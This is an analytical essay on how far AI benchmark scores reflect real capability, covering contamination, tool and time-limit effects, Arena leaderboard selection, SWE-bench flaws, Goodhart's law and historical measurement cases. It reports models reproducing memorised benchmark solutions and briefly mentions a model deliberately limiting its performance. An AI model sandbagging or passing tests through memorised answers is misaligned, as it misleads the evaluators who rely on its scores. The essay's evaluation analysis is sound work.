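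A new exam, like a rewritten one, can show whether a model's score depends on having seen the answers. Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 42.3% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The exam took place after Mythos Preview's training data ended, so leaked solutions can't explain its score. Two of the three AI judges were Anthropic models, but the third, from Google, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions.

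Testers can also check for memorised answers by removing the search and thinking that a test is meant to require. Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with web search on BrowseComp, a test of finding facts that are hard to find online. With search and thinking turned off, it still scored 24.0%. Some of those answers involved long deductions, so Anthropic considers 15.1%, the score when only short answers are counted, a better upper limit on what the model had memorised.

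### Changing the tools and the time limit

A model's score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and settings testers use to get it to show what it can do. Anthropic tested two models with and without tools. For the first three benchmarks in the table, the tools ran Python code and cropped images. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the tools included web search.

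| Benchmark | Opus 4.6: without → with tools | Mythos Preview: without → with tools | Mythos Preview's lead: without → with tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ScreenSpot-Pro (finding items on a screen) | 57.7% → 83.1% | 79.5% → 92.8% | 21.8 → 9.7 points |
| FigQA (figures from biology papers) | 58.5% → 75.1% | 79.7% → 89.0% | 21.2 → 13.9 points |
| CharXiv Reasoning | 61.5% → 78.9% | 86.1% → 93.2% | 24.6 → 14.3 points |
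| Humanity's Last Exam | 40.0% → 53.1% | 56.8% → 64.7% | 16.8 → 11.6 points |

Tools raised Opus 4.6's score on ScreenSpot-Pro by more than 25 points, more than Mythos Preview's lead over it without tools. Tools also seem to help the weaker model more, but on the first three benchmarks this is mostly because scores can't go above 100%. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Mythos Preview's odds of success (the success rate divided by the failure rate) were 2.8 times Opus 4.6's without tools and 2.6 times with them. Tools can also change the order of closely matched models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Opus 4.6 by 7.3 points on ScreenSpot-Pro without tools but trailed it by 0.7 with them.

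Time limits also affect scores. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Because the limits are in real time, a model on a slow server completes fewer steps, so part of the score reflects the speed of the server. In the published comparison under the standard rules, Mythos Preview scored 82% and GPT-5.4 scored 75.1%, though GPT-5.4 ran with specialised software from OpenAI. After testers corrected faulty tasks and raised the limit to four hours, Mythos Preview scored 92.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 75.3%. Mythos Preview's lead was therefore about 7 points in the first comparison and 17 in the second.

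Marking can also affect the score. Anthropic found that an older Claude model it had used to mark two of its image benchmarks sometimes produced badly formatted marks for long answers, which lowered the scores.

A slow server or a faulty marker introduces error into a score, whereas tools and extra time let a model use abilities it already has. The scores with and without tools are both correct, but for different conditions. A hospital should test a model with the tools its staff will use. A regulator who wants to know what a determined user could do needs the strongest realistic setup, and should treat results from any weaker setup as a lower bound. A score may also be low because the model or its developer deliberately limited its performance.

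### Choosing which results to publish

Developers can also raise a score by running a test several times and publishing only the best result. Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then estimates a strength π for each model, such that model i beats model j with probability πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models. They found that some developers could test many versions in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. To see how much this could matter, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models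 ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the two identical entries had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was only noise. That is true, but a developer who publishes the higher of two noisy scores biases the published score upward. If the versions are equally good and each score has a random error with standard deviation σ, the best score will on average be too high by 0.56σ for two versions, 1.54σ for 10 and 2.25σ for 50.

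The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. LMArena estimates that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes gains about 11 points, which implies a spread (σ) of about 5 points. Singh and colleagues' simulation gave a gain of about 100 points from only 10 versions, which would need a spread of 65. LMArena objects that Singh and colleagues chose their spread arbitrarily. Their paper also gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions, which is hard to reconcile with 100 points from 10, since testing more versions should increase the gain. LMArena's estimate seems more credible for versions of equal quality.

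LMArena also points out that new votes after release remove the effect of luck, but those votes don't remove a real difference between the version voters saw and the version people can use. According to an LMArena statement reproduced in Willison (2025), Llama 4's entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." Its score may have accurately measured how much voters liked that version, but it was poor evidence about the one Meta released to the public.

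Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every result permanently, including those from private tests. LMArena planned instead that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, the released model's score would be marked as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. Either rule would help, but full publication would also show how many attempts a developer had needed.

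### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. In each task, the model receives a bug report and the code as it was before the fix. It passes only if its own fix satisfies tests it can't see. Some of these tests rejected correct fixes, so OpenAI set out to produce a cleaner version. It hired 93 developers for this, according to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025). Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

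It soon became a standard measure of coding ability. Developers reported their scores on it when they released new models, and OpenAI tracked the same kind of ability in its safety framework. Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures reflected limits in the models' ability.

In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI reported on the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required details that the bug report didn't mention, such as a function with a particular name. Others checked for fixes to bugs that weren't part of the task.

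OpenAI also found that models had been exposed to some of the answers. It used GPT-5 to question three other models about the tasks, and all three sometimes reproduced the original fix or exact task details. Gemini 3 Flash did so after receiving only a task's ID number. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that was not in the bug report, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had introduced it. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and stopped reporting scores on it.

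About 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, are flawed. Two months later, Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, failing only about 30 tasks. It must therefore have passed at least 50 of the flawed ones, unless the versions of the tests differed. It may have guessed what some of the hidden tests required, but an obvious alternative is that it remembered the solutions.

Anthropic checked for memorisation by having a Claude model compare each fix with the original and estimate the probability that the fix was memorised. Removing the suspicious tasks, which made up 8% to 15% of each of three SWE-bench versions, reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concluded that memorisation doesn't explain the improvement, though it acknowledged signs that the model had memorised some of the harder tasks. So SWE-bench Verified could still show that one model was well ahead of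 another, even though 93.9% was no longer a believable estimate of the share of such bugs the model could fix without relying on memory.

Some benchmark errors made models look better without any memorisation. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8% of the fixes that passed the tests were wrong. Another study covered 251 fixes by an early GPT-4 agent on the original SWE-bench. In about a third of these cases, the bug report contained the complete solution.

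OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. Leading models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. But OpenAI estimated in the audit that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks were too easy because their tests let incomplete fixes pass. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

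The flaws in SWE-bench Verified had been there since 2024. They mattered less while models were failing many sound tasks, because those tasks could separate strong models from weak ones. Once the best models had solved nearly all the sound tasks, most of the remaining differences in their scores came from the flawed ones.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A simple model shows how this can happen:

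score = ability + test-specific skill

Test-specific skill is anything that helps on this test and nowhere else, such as having seen the questions. Before anyone trains for the test, let ability have a standard deviation of 10 points across models and test-specific skill a standard deviation of 3, with no correlation between them. The score is then an excellent proxy, and its correlation with ability is:

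10 / √(10² + 3²) ≈ 0.96

Now a government starts awarding contracts by score. A point of ability costs a developer $1 million, but a point of test-specific skill costs only $200,000. With $5 million, a developer can gain 5 points by improving the model or 25 by preparing it for the test. If some developers choose preparation and the standard deviation of test-specific skill rises to 20, the correlation falls to:

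10 / √(10² + 20²) ≈ 0.45

No model has become less able, and the test hasn't changed. The old correlation of 0.96 was real, but it held only while nobody had a reason to raise scores without improving ability.

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four forms of the law in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). The regressional form can occur without bad behaviour, because selecting the highest score also selects for good luck and test-specific skill, as when a developer publishes the best of several equally capable Arena entries. In the extremal form, a relationship that holds over the usual range stops holding at the extremes, as happened when models had solved nearly all the sound tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

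The causal form occurs when someone raises the proxy without affecting the goal. Training a model on leaked answers raises its score without making it better at programming, just as holding a match to a thermometer raises the reading without warming the room. In the adversarial form, people with other aims exploit a measure because they know someone relies on it. Developers competing for government contracts are an example.

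The remedies differ too. Retesting the winner on new questions corrects for luck, and harder tasks help at the extremes. But neither helps much against a developer who can easily prepare for the new questions, so a regulator who expects that would have to keep some of the tests secret.

### When effort moves to the tested abilities

Developers can also raise a partial measure honestly and still give a misleading impression of progress. Suppose a construct consists of ten equally important abilities, a test measures four of them, and a developer can add 40 points of improvement in total. If the developer spreads the points evenly, every ability rises by 4 points, and so do the test score and the true average. If the developer improves only the four tested abilities, the test score rises by 10 points, while the true average still rises by 4. The gains on the test are genuine, but the score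 overstates overall progress by a factor of 2.5. Similarly uneven gains made IQ comparisons between generations misleading in the Flynn effect.

Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model for the same number of steps, with data from Chatbot Arena making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, the copies had win rates of 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% against a fixed rival, where 50% would mean the two models were equally good. On MMLU, a broad exam, the added Arena data brought no gain, with scores of 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. LMArena objects that the ArenaHard result doesn't show that the same training would raise a model's rank in real votes, because an AI judge marks ArenaHard.

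Defenders of broad indexes can reply that developers train on thousands of varied tasks, not just one benchmark, and that this may improve untested abilities too. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) offer evidence on both sides in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They trained Olmo 3, a model with public training data, on reworded equivalents of half the questions in a benchmark, then tested it on the other half and on a related benchmark.

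Accuracy on the unseen half of MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories, rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Accuracy on a related set of detective puzzles stayed at about 28%, but that is close to guessing, so this result is weak evidence either way. A gain like the one on MuSR would persist if the questions were rewritten, because the model does just as well on questions it hasn't seen. The CharXiv result therefore makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out heavy practice on one type of question.

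The result was different for short programming tasks. Training on reworded tasks from the MBPP benchmark raised scores on the half not used in training from 46.4% to 53.6%, and on HumanEval, one of the regulator's four benchmarks, from 55.3% to 67.0%. Training on exact copies of the MBPP tasks didn't improve HumanEval scores. This partly supports the defenders' reply, at least for two similar tests.

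Developers may not need to avoid this kind of practice. If they trained a model on nearly every task that people care about, narrow gains could add up to a very useful system. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this but want developers to be open about the practice. A score would then be evidence about the tasks covered in training and much weaker evidence about anything new.

To test the reply properly, researchers could give three identical copies of a model the same amount of extra training, the first on one type of task, the second on ten types and the third on a hundred. They would then test all the copies on abilities they had chosen in advance and kept secret from the trainers. The original model would have to score well above chance on these tests, unlike Olmo 3 on the detective puzzles. If the gains on the secret tests grew with the variety of training, the reply would be right, and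 an index could remain informative even while developers trained for it. This result would also support the "deep" view of general capability over the "contingent" one. A regulator could run a simpler version by keeping one unpublished test for each published one and comparing how much the two scores rise with each new model.

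## Case histories from science, medicine and public policy

Scientists, doctors and governments relied on partial measures long before AI evaluators did, and in some cases we now know how well the measures worked. The table outlines five of these cases.

| What people measured | What it stood for | Why they accepted it | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expansion of a fluid in a tube | Temperature | Some instruments agreed closely with others of their kind | Scientists corrected the scale in stages until it became very precise |
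| Premature heartbeats | Risk of death after a heart attack | Patients who had more of them died more often | Drugs that suppressed them raised deaths |
| Life expectancy, schooling and income | Human development | All three seemed basic to a decent life | The index survived, but economists criticised both its old and its new formula |
| Rules for starting and running a firm | Business climate | Experts could report the rules in the same way everywhere | Staff altered data under pressure, and the World Bank ended the index |
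| IQ | Intellectual disability | The clinical definition includes a low IQ | The US Supreme Court rejected a fixed line at 70 |

### Temperature: validation with no independent standard

Eighteenth-century scientists had no better instrument to check a thermometer against. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher Hasok Chang, describes how scientists overcame this problem. They began with fixed points, such as the boiling point of water, but even these were hard to establish. In 1776 the Royal Society set up a committee on the problem because the best thermometers gave boiling points that differed by several degrees Fahrenheit, according to Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air. The water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled, explosively.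 Steam at standard pressure proved to be a steadier reference than boiling water.

Thermometers that all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water can still disagree in between. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, one filled with alcohol reads 44 and one filled with water reads 26, according to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book. Chang calls the difficulty of choosing between them the problem of nomic measurement. To infer a temperature X from the height Y of a fluid, a scientist needs a law X = f(Y), but testing that law requires knowing X from some other source.

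De Luc tried to get around this by mixing hot and cold water and calculating how warm the mixture should be. On a scale where water boils at 80, a mixture that should have been at 40 measured 38.6 on a mercury thermometer, 33.7 on one filled with alcohol and 19.2 on one filled with water. Mercury looked best, but the calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton rejected that assumption, and nobody could check it without a thermometer they already trusted.

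In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. When an air thermometer read 350°C, two mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass read 360.5°C and 354°C. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. Regnault therefore used only air thermometers for temperatures above 100°C.

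This test needed hardly any theory of heat, only the principle that a real quantity has one value in a given situation. It could rule out a type of thermometer but couldn't prove that the remaining type was right. If two types had each been consistent but disagreed with each other, Regnault would have had no way to choose.

Progress after that came from what Chang calls epistemic iteration, in which scientists use an imperfect standard to get results that then improve the standard. NYU's notes illustrate it with an experiment by Daniel Fahrenheit, who wanted the temperature of a mixture of two fluids but found that the vessel's own temperature affected the result. If the fluids alone would settle at 65°C and the vessel has a quarter of their heat capacity, starting the vessel at 50°C gives a mixture at 62°C. Starting the vessel at 62°C gives 64.4°C, and starting it at 64.4°C gives 64.9°C.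 Each round removes four-fifths of the remaining error, and the experimenter doesn't need to know the right answer in advance.

Agreement between different methods helped too. Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, a thermocouple and alcohol thermometers, and all of them gave about −40°C. Each instrument's accuracy was open to doubt in such extreme cold, but such different instruments were unlikely to all be wrong by the same amount.

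### Does intelligence offer the same foothold?

Evaluators could apply Regnault's test to AI now. Epoch AI sets its capability scale by fixing the scores of two models, much as scientists calibrated thermometers at the freezing and boiling points of water. If someone built a second index from different benchmarks and fixed the same two scores, the indexes would agree on those two models but could disagree on all others, as mercury and alcohol thermometers did at other temperatures. To measure the disagreement, evaluators could repeatedly split the benchmarks in half at random, build an index from each half, and compare the scores the two indexes give to other models.

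Disagreements between indexes of AI ability would be harder to interpret than those Regnault found between thermometers. When two thermometers differed, scientists concluded that at least one was wrong, because they assumed there was only one temperature to measure. If an index built from text and an index built from images ranked models differently, one might be faulty, or they might be measuring separate abilities.

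A capability index could also rank models correctly without correctly measuring the distances between them. *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* makes this distinction for heat. A thermoscope shows which of two things is hotter, while a thermometer also shows by how much. The psychologist Joel Michell argues that the history of temperature doesn't show that every attribute with degrees can be measured as a quantity. He regards mathematical ability as a collection of different capacities, so there may be no common unit in which one student has twice as much of it as another.

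Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, replies that this argument would rule out even ranking students by ability. If one student can do only geometry and another only algebra, neither has more of the collection that Michell defines as ability, so the definition doesn't put them in order. Psychologists can instead treat ability as an unobserved cause of students' answers, and that cause might well be a quantity. But they then have to propose a specific quantitative theory and test it, and Larroulet Philippi thinks few do.

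Larroulet Philippi considers earthquakes a closer parallel than heat. Early earthquake scales combined effects such as panic, fallen plaster and cracks in the ground, much as an index combines benchmarks. In 1935 Charles Richter instead defined magnitude as the cause of a seismometer's reading once other influences, such as distance, had been removed. This definition would have failed if stations at different distances had given the same earthquake different magnitudes, or if the ratio between the readings for two earthquakes had changed with distance. Richter began with southern California only, and later attempts to extend the scale exposed problems that led to better scales.

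The formula behind Epoch's index allows a similar test. In its simplest form, it implies that for a model with capability C, on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α:

ln[score / (1 − score)] = α(C − D)

Call the left-hand side L. For any three models:

(L₁ − L₂) / (L₂ − L₃) = (C₁ − C₂) / (C₂ − C₃)

This ratio doesn't depend on a benchmark's difficulty or slope, so it should be the same on every benchmark. Suppose three models score 88%, 73% and 50% on one benchmark, which gives a ratio of 1. If the second and third score 27% and 12% on a harder benchmark, the first should score 50%. A score of 73% would give a ratio of 2, and if chance couldn't explain the difference, a single number for each model would not be enough to account for the scores. Some failures are already known, such as the errors in Epoch's predictions for GeoBench. So the index is probably somewhere between a thermoscope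 and a thermometer. Researchers can use these tests to check whether intelligence behaves like temperature, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

### Surrogate endpoints and the CAST trial

A trial of a heart drug may need thousands of patients and several years to show a difference in deaths, so researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, a marker such as blood pressure that stands in for the outcome patients care about. One such marker was the number of premature heartbeats after a heart attack. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) describe these beats in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* as a risk factor for death that doctors often treated with drugs. It seemed reasonable to expect that suppressing the beats would save lives.

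The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began testing this in 1987. Patients first took the drugs in an open-label phase, and the investigators randomised only those who responded, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. The drugs had therefore already improved the surrogate measure in the patients who entered the main comparison.

NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reports that 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. Those are death rates of 8.3% and 3.5%, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Wiki Journal Club gives rates of 5.7% and 2.2% for arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest, the events the drugs were supposed to prevent. The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989 and a third, moricizine, in August 1991, each time because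 of excess deaths.

The correlation between premature beats and death was real, but it came from patients whose beats nobody had altered. Suppose that 10% of patients with frequent premature beats die within a year, against 5% of patients with few. A drug that suppresses the beats looks as if it should prevent five deaths in every 100 patients. But if damage to the heart causes both the beats and the deaths, the risk stays at 10% after the beats have gone. If the drug also triggers a fatal rhythm in another 5%, the risk rises to 15%. In a simple linear model:

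effect on outcome = (effect on marker × marker's own effect on outcome) + effect by other routes

A correlation between the marker and the outcome in untreated patients can overstate the marker's own effect, because a third factor may affect both. The correlation also provides no information about the last term, which depends on the drug.

The statistician Ross Prentice published criteria for surrogates in 1989, the year CAST stopped its first two drugs. The treatment must affect the surrogate, the treatment must affect the outcome, and the surrogate must be associated with the outcome. The fourth and hardest criterion is that the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, those who had the treatment and those who didn't should then run the same risk:

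P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

The CAST drugs failed this test. Treated patients had fewer premature beats, which normally goes with a lower risk, yet more of them died.

The criteria are difficult to use. Checking the second and fourth requires a trial that has already measured the outcome, which is what the surrogate was meant to avoid. A trial, especially a small one, can also miss a remaining effect of treatment. Statisticians have since examined many trials together to see whether treatments that change the surrogate more also change the outcome more.

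Trials have shown that doctors can make a reasonable forecast of a statin's benefit from how much it lowers LDL cholesterol. In a Scandinavian trial published in 1994, simvastatin lowered LDL cholesterol by 35% in people with heart disease. Over about five years, 182 of the 2,221 patients on the drug died, compared with 256 of the 2,223 on placebo. A combined analysis of 26 statin trials in 2010 found that each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL cholesterol cut heart attacks, strokes and related events by about a fifth.

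This record didn't hold for every drug. Torcetrapib lowered LDL cholesterol by about 25% and greatly raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol. But in a trial of some 15,000 people that ended in 2006, 93 people taking it died, compared with 59 in the control group. The drug also raised blood pressure, which cholesterol readings don't measure.

For AI models, new training methods are the equivalent of new drugs. A benchmark that closely tracked performance on real work while developers mostly made models larger may stop tracking it when they adopt a different method. Evaluators can adapt Prentice's fourth criterion by comparing models with the same score but different training. If models trained in the new way do worse at real work, the score has missed part of the method's effect. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra may be an example, since they roughly tied on Epoch's index but were 17 points apart on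 Epoch's own work, although two models are far too few to identify the cause.

### The Human Development Index and concepts too loose for one measure

Premature heartbeats stood in for death, which has a clear definition, but many policy measures stand in for something much vaguer. *A Theory of Measurement* (Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller, 2016) distinguishes pinpoint concepts, such as the mortality rate, from "Ballung" concepts, such as health, poverty and disability. The philosopher Otto Neurath borrowed the term from the German word for a congested urban area with no clear edge. Things that fall under a Ballung concept resemble each other without all sharing one defining feature. General intelligence, with the four meanings people give it, looks like a Ballung concept.

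Bradburn and colleagues describe three ways to represent a broad concept such as health. Researchers can narrow it to one precise feature, which discards most of the meaning. They can list several indicators in a table, which keeps more of the meaning but often can't produce a ranking. When European countries have mixed results on different indicators of health, Bradburn and colleagues hold that there is no fact about which population is healthier. Researchers can also combine the indicators into an index. This ranks everything, but somebody has to choose the weights, and the result is a new concept.

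One widely used depression scale weights symptoms badly. It gives up to four points for suicidality, six for insomnia and four for fidgeting, so a drug that only helped patients fidget less and sleep better could appear to relieve depression.

The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index (HDI) takes the third approach. It puts life expectancy, education and income on scales from 0 to 1 and combines them. Until 2010 it used the ordinary average, so an equal gain in one could make up for any loss in another. The programme changed to the geometric mean to end this perfect substitution, as VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* explains.

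Bill Easterly and Laura Freschi objected, in NYU DRI's *The First Law of Development Stats* (2010), that the new Human Development Index formula made Africa look worse. The arithmetic supports them. A country with scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 drops from 0.40 to 0.36 under the geometric mean, while one with the same gaps between higher scores, 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55, drops only from 0.75 to 0.73. Rodríguez (2010), in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, replied for the UN Development Programme that the method should be judged on whether it makes sense, not on which region it makes look better or worse. That seems correct, but it means the programme has to defend the trade-offs in the formula.

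Those trade-offs are hard to defend. Ravallion, in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, points out that the new formula greatly reduced the weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones. In 2010 the scales for life expectancy and income started at 20 years and $163 per person, and income entered as a logarithm. In a country with income y and life expectancy L, the extra income per person that would raise the index as much as one more year of life is therefore about:

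y × ln(y / 163) / (L − 20)

The table applies this to two invented countries. The "ordinary average" column uses the same scales, so that only the averaging differs.

| Country | One year of life, ordinary average | One year of life, geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income $500, life expectancy 50 | $51 | $19 |
| Income $40,000, life expectancy 80 | $4,110 | $3,670 |

Both formulas value a year of life far less in the poor country, and the reform widened the gap. Few people would endorse either set of values if they saw it written down. The reform corrected perfect substitution, which was a visible fault, but its effect on the value of a year of life was much harder to see.

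The choice of formula matters less for rankings than for trade-offs. *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index* compared the new index (HDI) with alternatives that Ravallion had proposed and found that they ranked countries similarly. Where they differed, the paper judged the 2010 formula arguably more consistent with the aims of the index. So the HDI may be good enough to show roughly where a country stands, but a finance minister shouldn't use it to choose between a clinic and a road. An AI regulator faces the same problem, because two formulas can agree on nearly every ranking and still differ greatly in how much improvement in, say, mathematics makes up for a given loss in memory.

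### Doing Business

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report also reduced a loose concept to one number, ranking about 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to start a firm, get electricity, register property, pay taxes and so on. To make the answers comparable, it asked local experts about a standard firm, usually in the country's largest business city. The report left out corruption, security, economic stability, market size and workforce skills, all of which an investor would want to know.

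The World Bank's Doing Business index mainly recorded what the law required, which may differ from what firms experience. In 2015 Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett tested three of its indicators directly against a criterion, the World Bank's own surveys of firms. They found not even a modest match between the legally required times and the times firms reported.

Governments still cared about the ranking. In 2012 Russia's president ordered the country to climb from 120th place to 20th by 2018, and it had reached 31st by then. Some of the reforms behind such climbs were surely useful, but a government with a target like this has a strong incentive to change only the rules that the ranking measures, as Goodhart's law predicts. *A Landmark Victory* (Oakland Institute, 2021) went further and blamed the rankings for pushing governments to dismantle labour rights and environmental safeguards.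 The institute is a campaign group that had long opposed the ranking, and a change in the law after a ranking doesn't show that the ranking caused it.

According to Conversable Economist's *The World Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report* (2021), insiders at the Bank, under pressure from national governments, pushed researchers to change their findings, and the researchers did so. The Bank later corrected China's rank in the 2018 report from 78th to 85th. According to the investigation, as described in Norvan Reports' *World Bank Group to discontinue 'Doing Business' report*, a manager overruled the team working on the 2020 report and told it not to recognise three reforms in Azerbaijan.

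Staff had reported irregularities internally in June 2020, and the Bank paused the next edition. It ended the series on 16 September 2021, saying that trust in its research was "vital" (World Bank (2021)). Eight days earlier, the Bank's evaluators had circulated a draft study of how countries used the indicators, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*.

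The single ranking worsened two separate faults, narrow coverage and altered data. Even with honest data, it would have left out corruption. Where many countries have similar scores, a small change in the data moves a country several places, and the new rank makes headlines. The Bank's replacement, Business Ready, which began in 2024, includes surveys of firms and reports separate scores for regulation, public services and how well things work in practice. It has no overall ranking, so in Bradburn and colleagues' terms it is a table rather than an index.

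### IQ cut-offs in death-penalty cases

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court ruled that executing intellectually disabled people is unconstitutional but let the states decide who qualifies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause’s Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026). The usual definition requires a low IQ and a lack of basic social and practical skills, both present before the age of 18. Florida's courts read the state's law as requiring an IQ of 70 or below before a defendant could present any other evidence of disability. Freddie Lee Hall had scored 71, 73 and 80 at various times, according to The New York Times, so Florida's Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that the state could execute him.

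The US Supreme Court struck down this rule in May 2014 by five votes to four, because it created "an unacceptable risk" that states would execute people with intellectual disabilities (SCOTUSblog's *Hall v. Florida*). The majority found that Florida treated the score as conclusive, when experts would also consider other evidence, and ignored the standard error of measurement, the typical size of the random error in a score (U.S. Supreme Court's *Hall v. Florida*). The Court said a score is best understood as a range, for example five points on either side.

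If the range covers 95% of cases, the standard error is about 2.5 points. A person whose true score is 68 will then score 71 or more about 16% of the time, and under Florida's rule the court would not have heard the other evidence. With the cutoff at 75, the same person would score too high only about once in 700 tests.

According to the National Association for Public Defense's summary of *Hall*, a defendant who scores 75 or below can present evidence about everyday functioning. About 2.5% of people score 70 or below and about 5% score 75 or below, so the new cutoff lets in roughly twice as many. This reduces the worse mistake, which is missing a defendant who is disabled. Many of those let in won't be disabled, but the test is now a screen, and the more thorough inquiry that follows corrects its false positives.

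Justice Samuel Alito complained in his dissent that the majority had relied on "the evolving standards of professional societies", according to Prison Legal News' *Florida’s IQ Rule for Death Penalty Exemption Unconstitutional*. His worry is fair, because those societies aren't accountable to voters and can change their definitions. But Florida had already adopted the profession's test, and it is hard to justify using the test while ignoring what its makers say about its accuracy.

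*Hall* left open how to combine several scores. Joseph Smith, a prisoner in Alabama, had scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. The range around his lowest score, 72, is 67 to 77, which includes 70. His average is 74.6. If the five errors were independent, the standard error of that average would be 2.5/√5, or about 1.1, and the range would be roughly 72 to 77, which excludes 70. But the errors may not be independent. The Flynn effect, for example, makes scores run too high on a test that its publisher hasn't recalibrated for years, and averaging several outdated tests wouldn't remove that error.

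The Supreme Court agreed to hear the question but dismissed the case in May 2026 without answering it, again by five votes to four (The Arc's *Hamm v. Smith Explained*). Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the Court was "not equipped in this case" to give useful guidance about multiple IQ scores (California Insider's *Supreme Court Dismisses Case on Death Penalty IQ Without Ruling*). A regulator with several indexes for one AI model would face the same choice between averaging them and acting on the most worrying one.

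### What convincing validation has in common

The outcomes of these cases don't depend on how impressive the first correlations were. Premature beats did predict death, and the legal indicators in *Doing Business* were careful and comparable. Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, help explain why such evidence can be too weak. They study well-being questionnaires and approve of the theory behind construct validation, which they compare to Chang's account of temperature. But they object that researchers in practice rely on statistical checks that a poor measure can pass.

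In a five-question scale of satisfaction with life, a single factor accounted for 66% of the variance in the answers. Scores also correlated 0.43 with interview ratings of how active 53 elderly people in Illinois were and how interested they were in directing their own learning. By the field's standards, this was adequate evidence that the scale was valid. But nearly everything to do with well-being correlates with nearly everything else, so two scales could both meet those standards and still give different results on whether money or friendship matters more.

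Another questionnaire asks how far 20 words for moods apply to a person. Its makers started with a long list of English words and used factor analysis to drop the ones that added little. The final list includes "attentive" and "alert" but leaves out joy, sadness and anxiety. An AI evaluator who trimmed a set of benchmarks in this way, keeping the ones that best reproduced the total, could easily drop the only test of an ability that mattered. Alexandrova adds in *Is Well-being a Number?*, on The Brains Blog, that researchers mostly check well-being questionnaires against similar questionnaires. The many studies that predict one AI benchmark from others have the same weakness.

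Regnault's comparisons and the statin trials could have counted against the measures they tested. Regnault rejected mercury thermometers for high temperatures because their readings disagreed with one another, and if lower cholesterol had not led to fewer heart attacks, the trials would have shown it. Both claims were also fairly narrow. Regnault claimed only that air thermometers were consistent, and the statin evidence supported cholesterol as a surrogate for one class of drugs. *Hall* similarly narrowed the role of IQ by limiting what a score could decide on its own. No comparable result could have shown that the HDI's weights were wrong, because nobody had specified an outcome that the index should predict.

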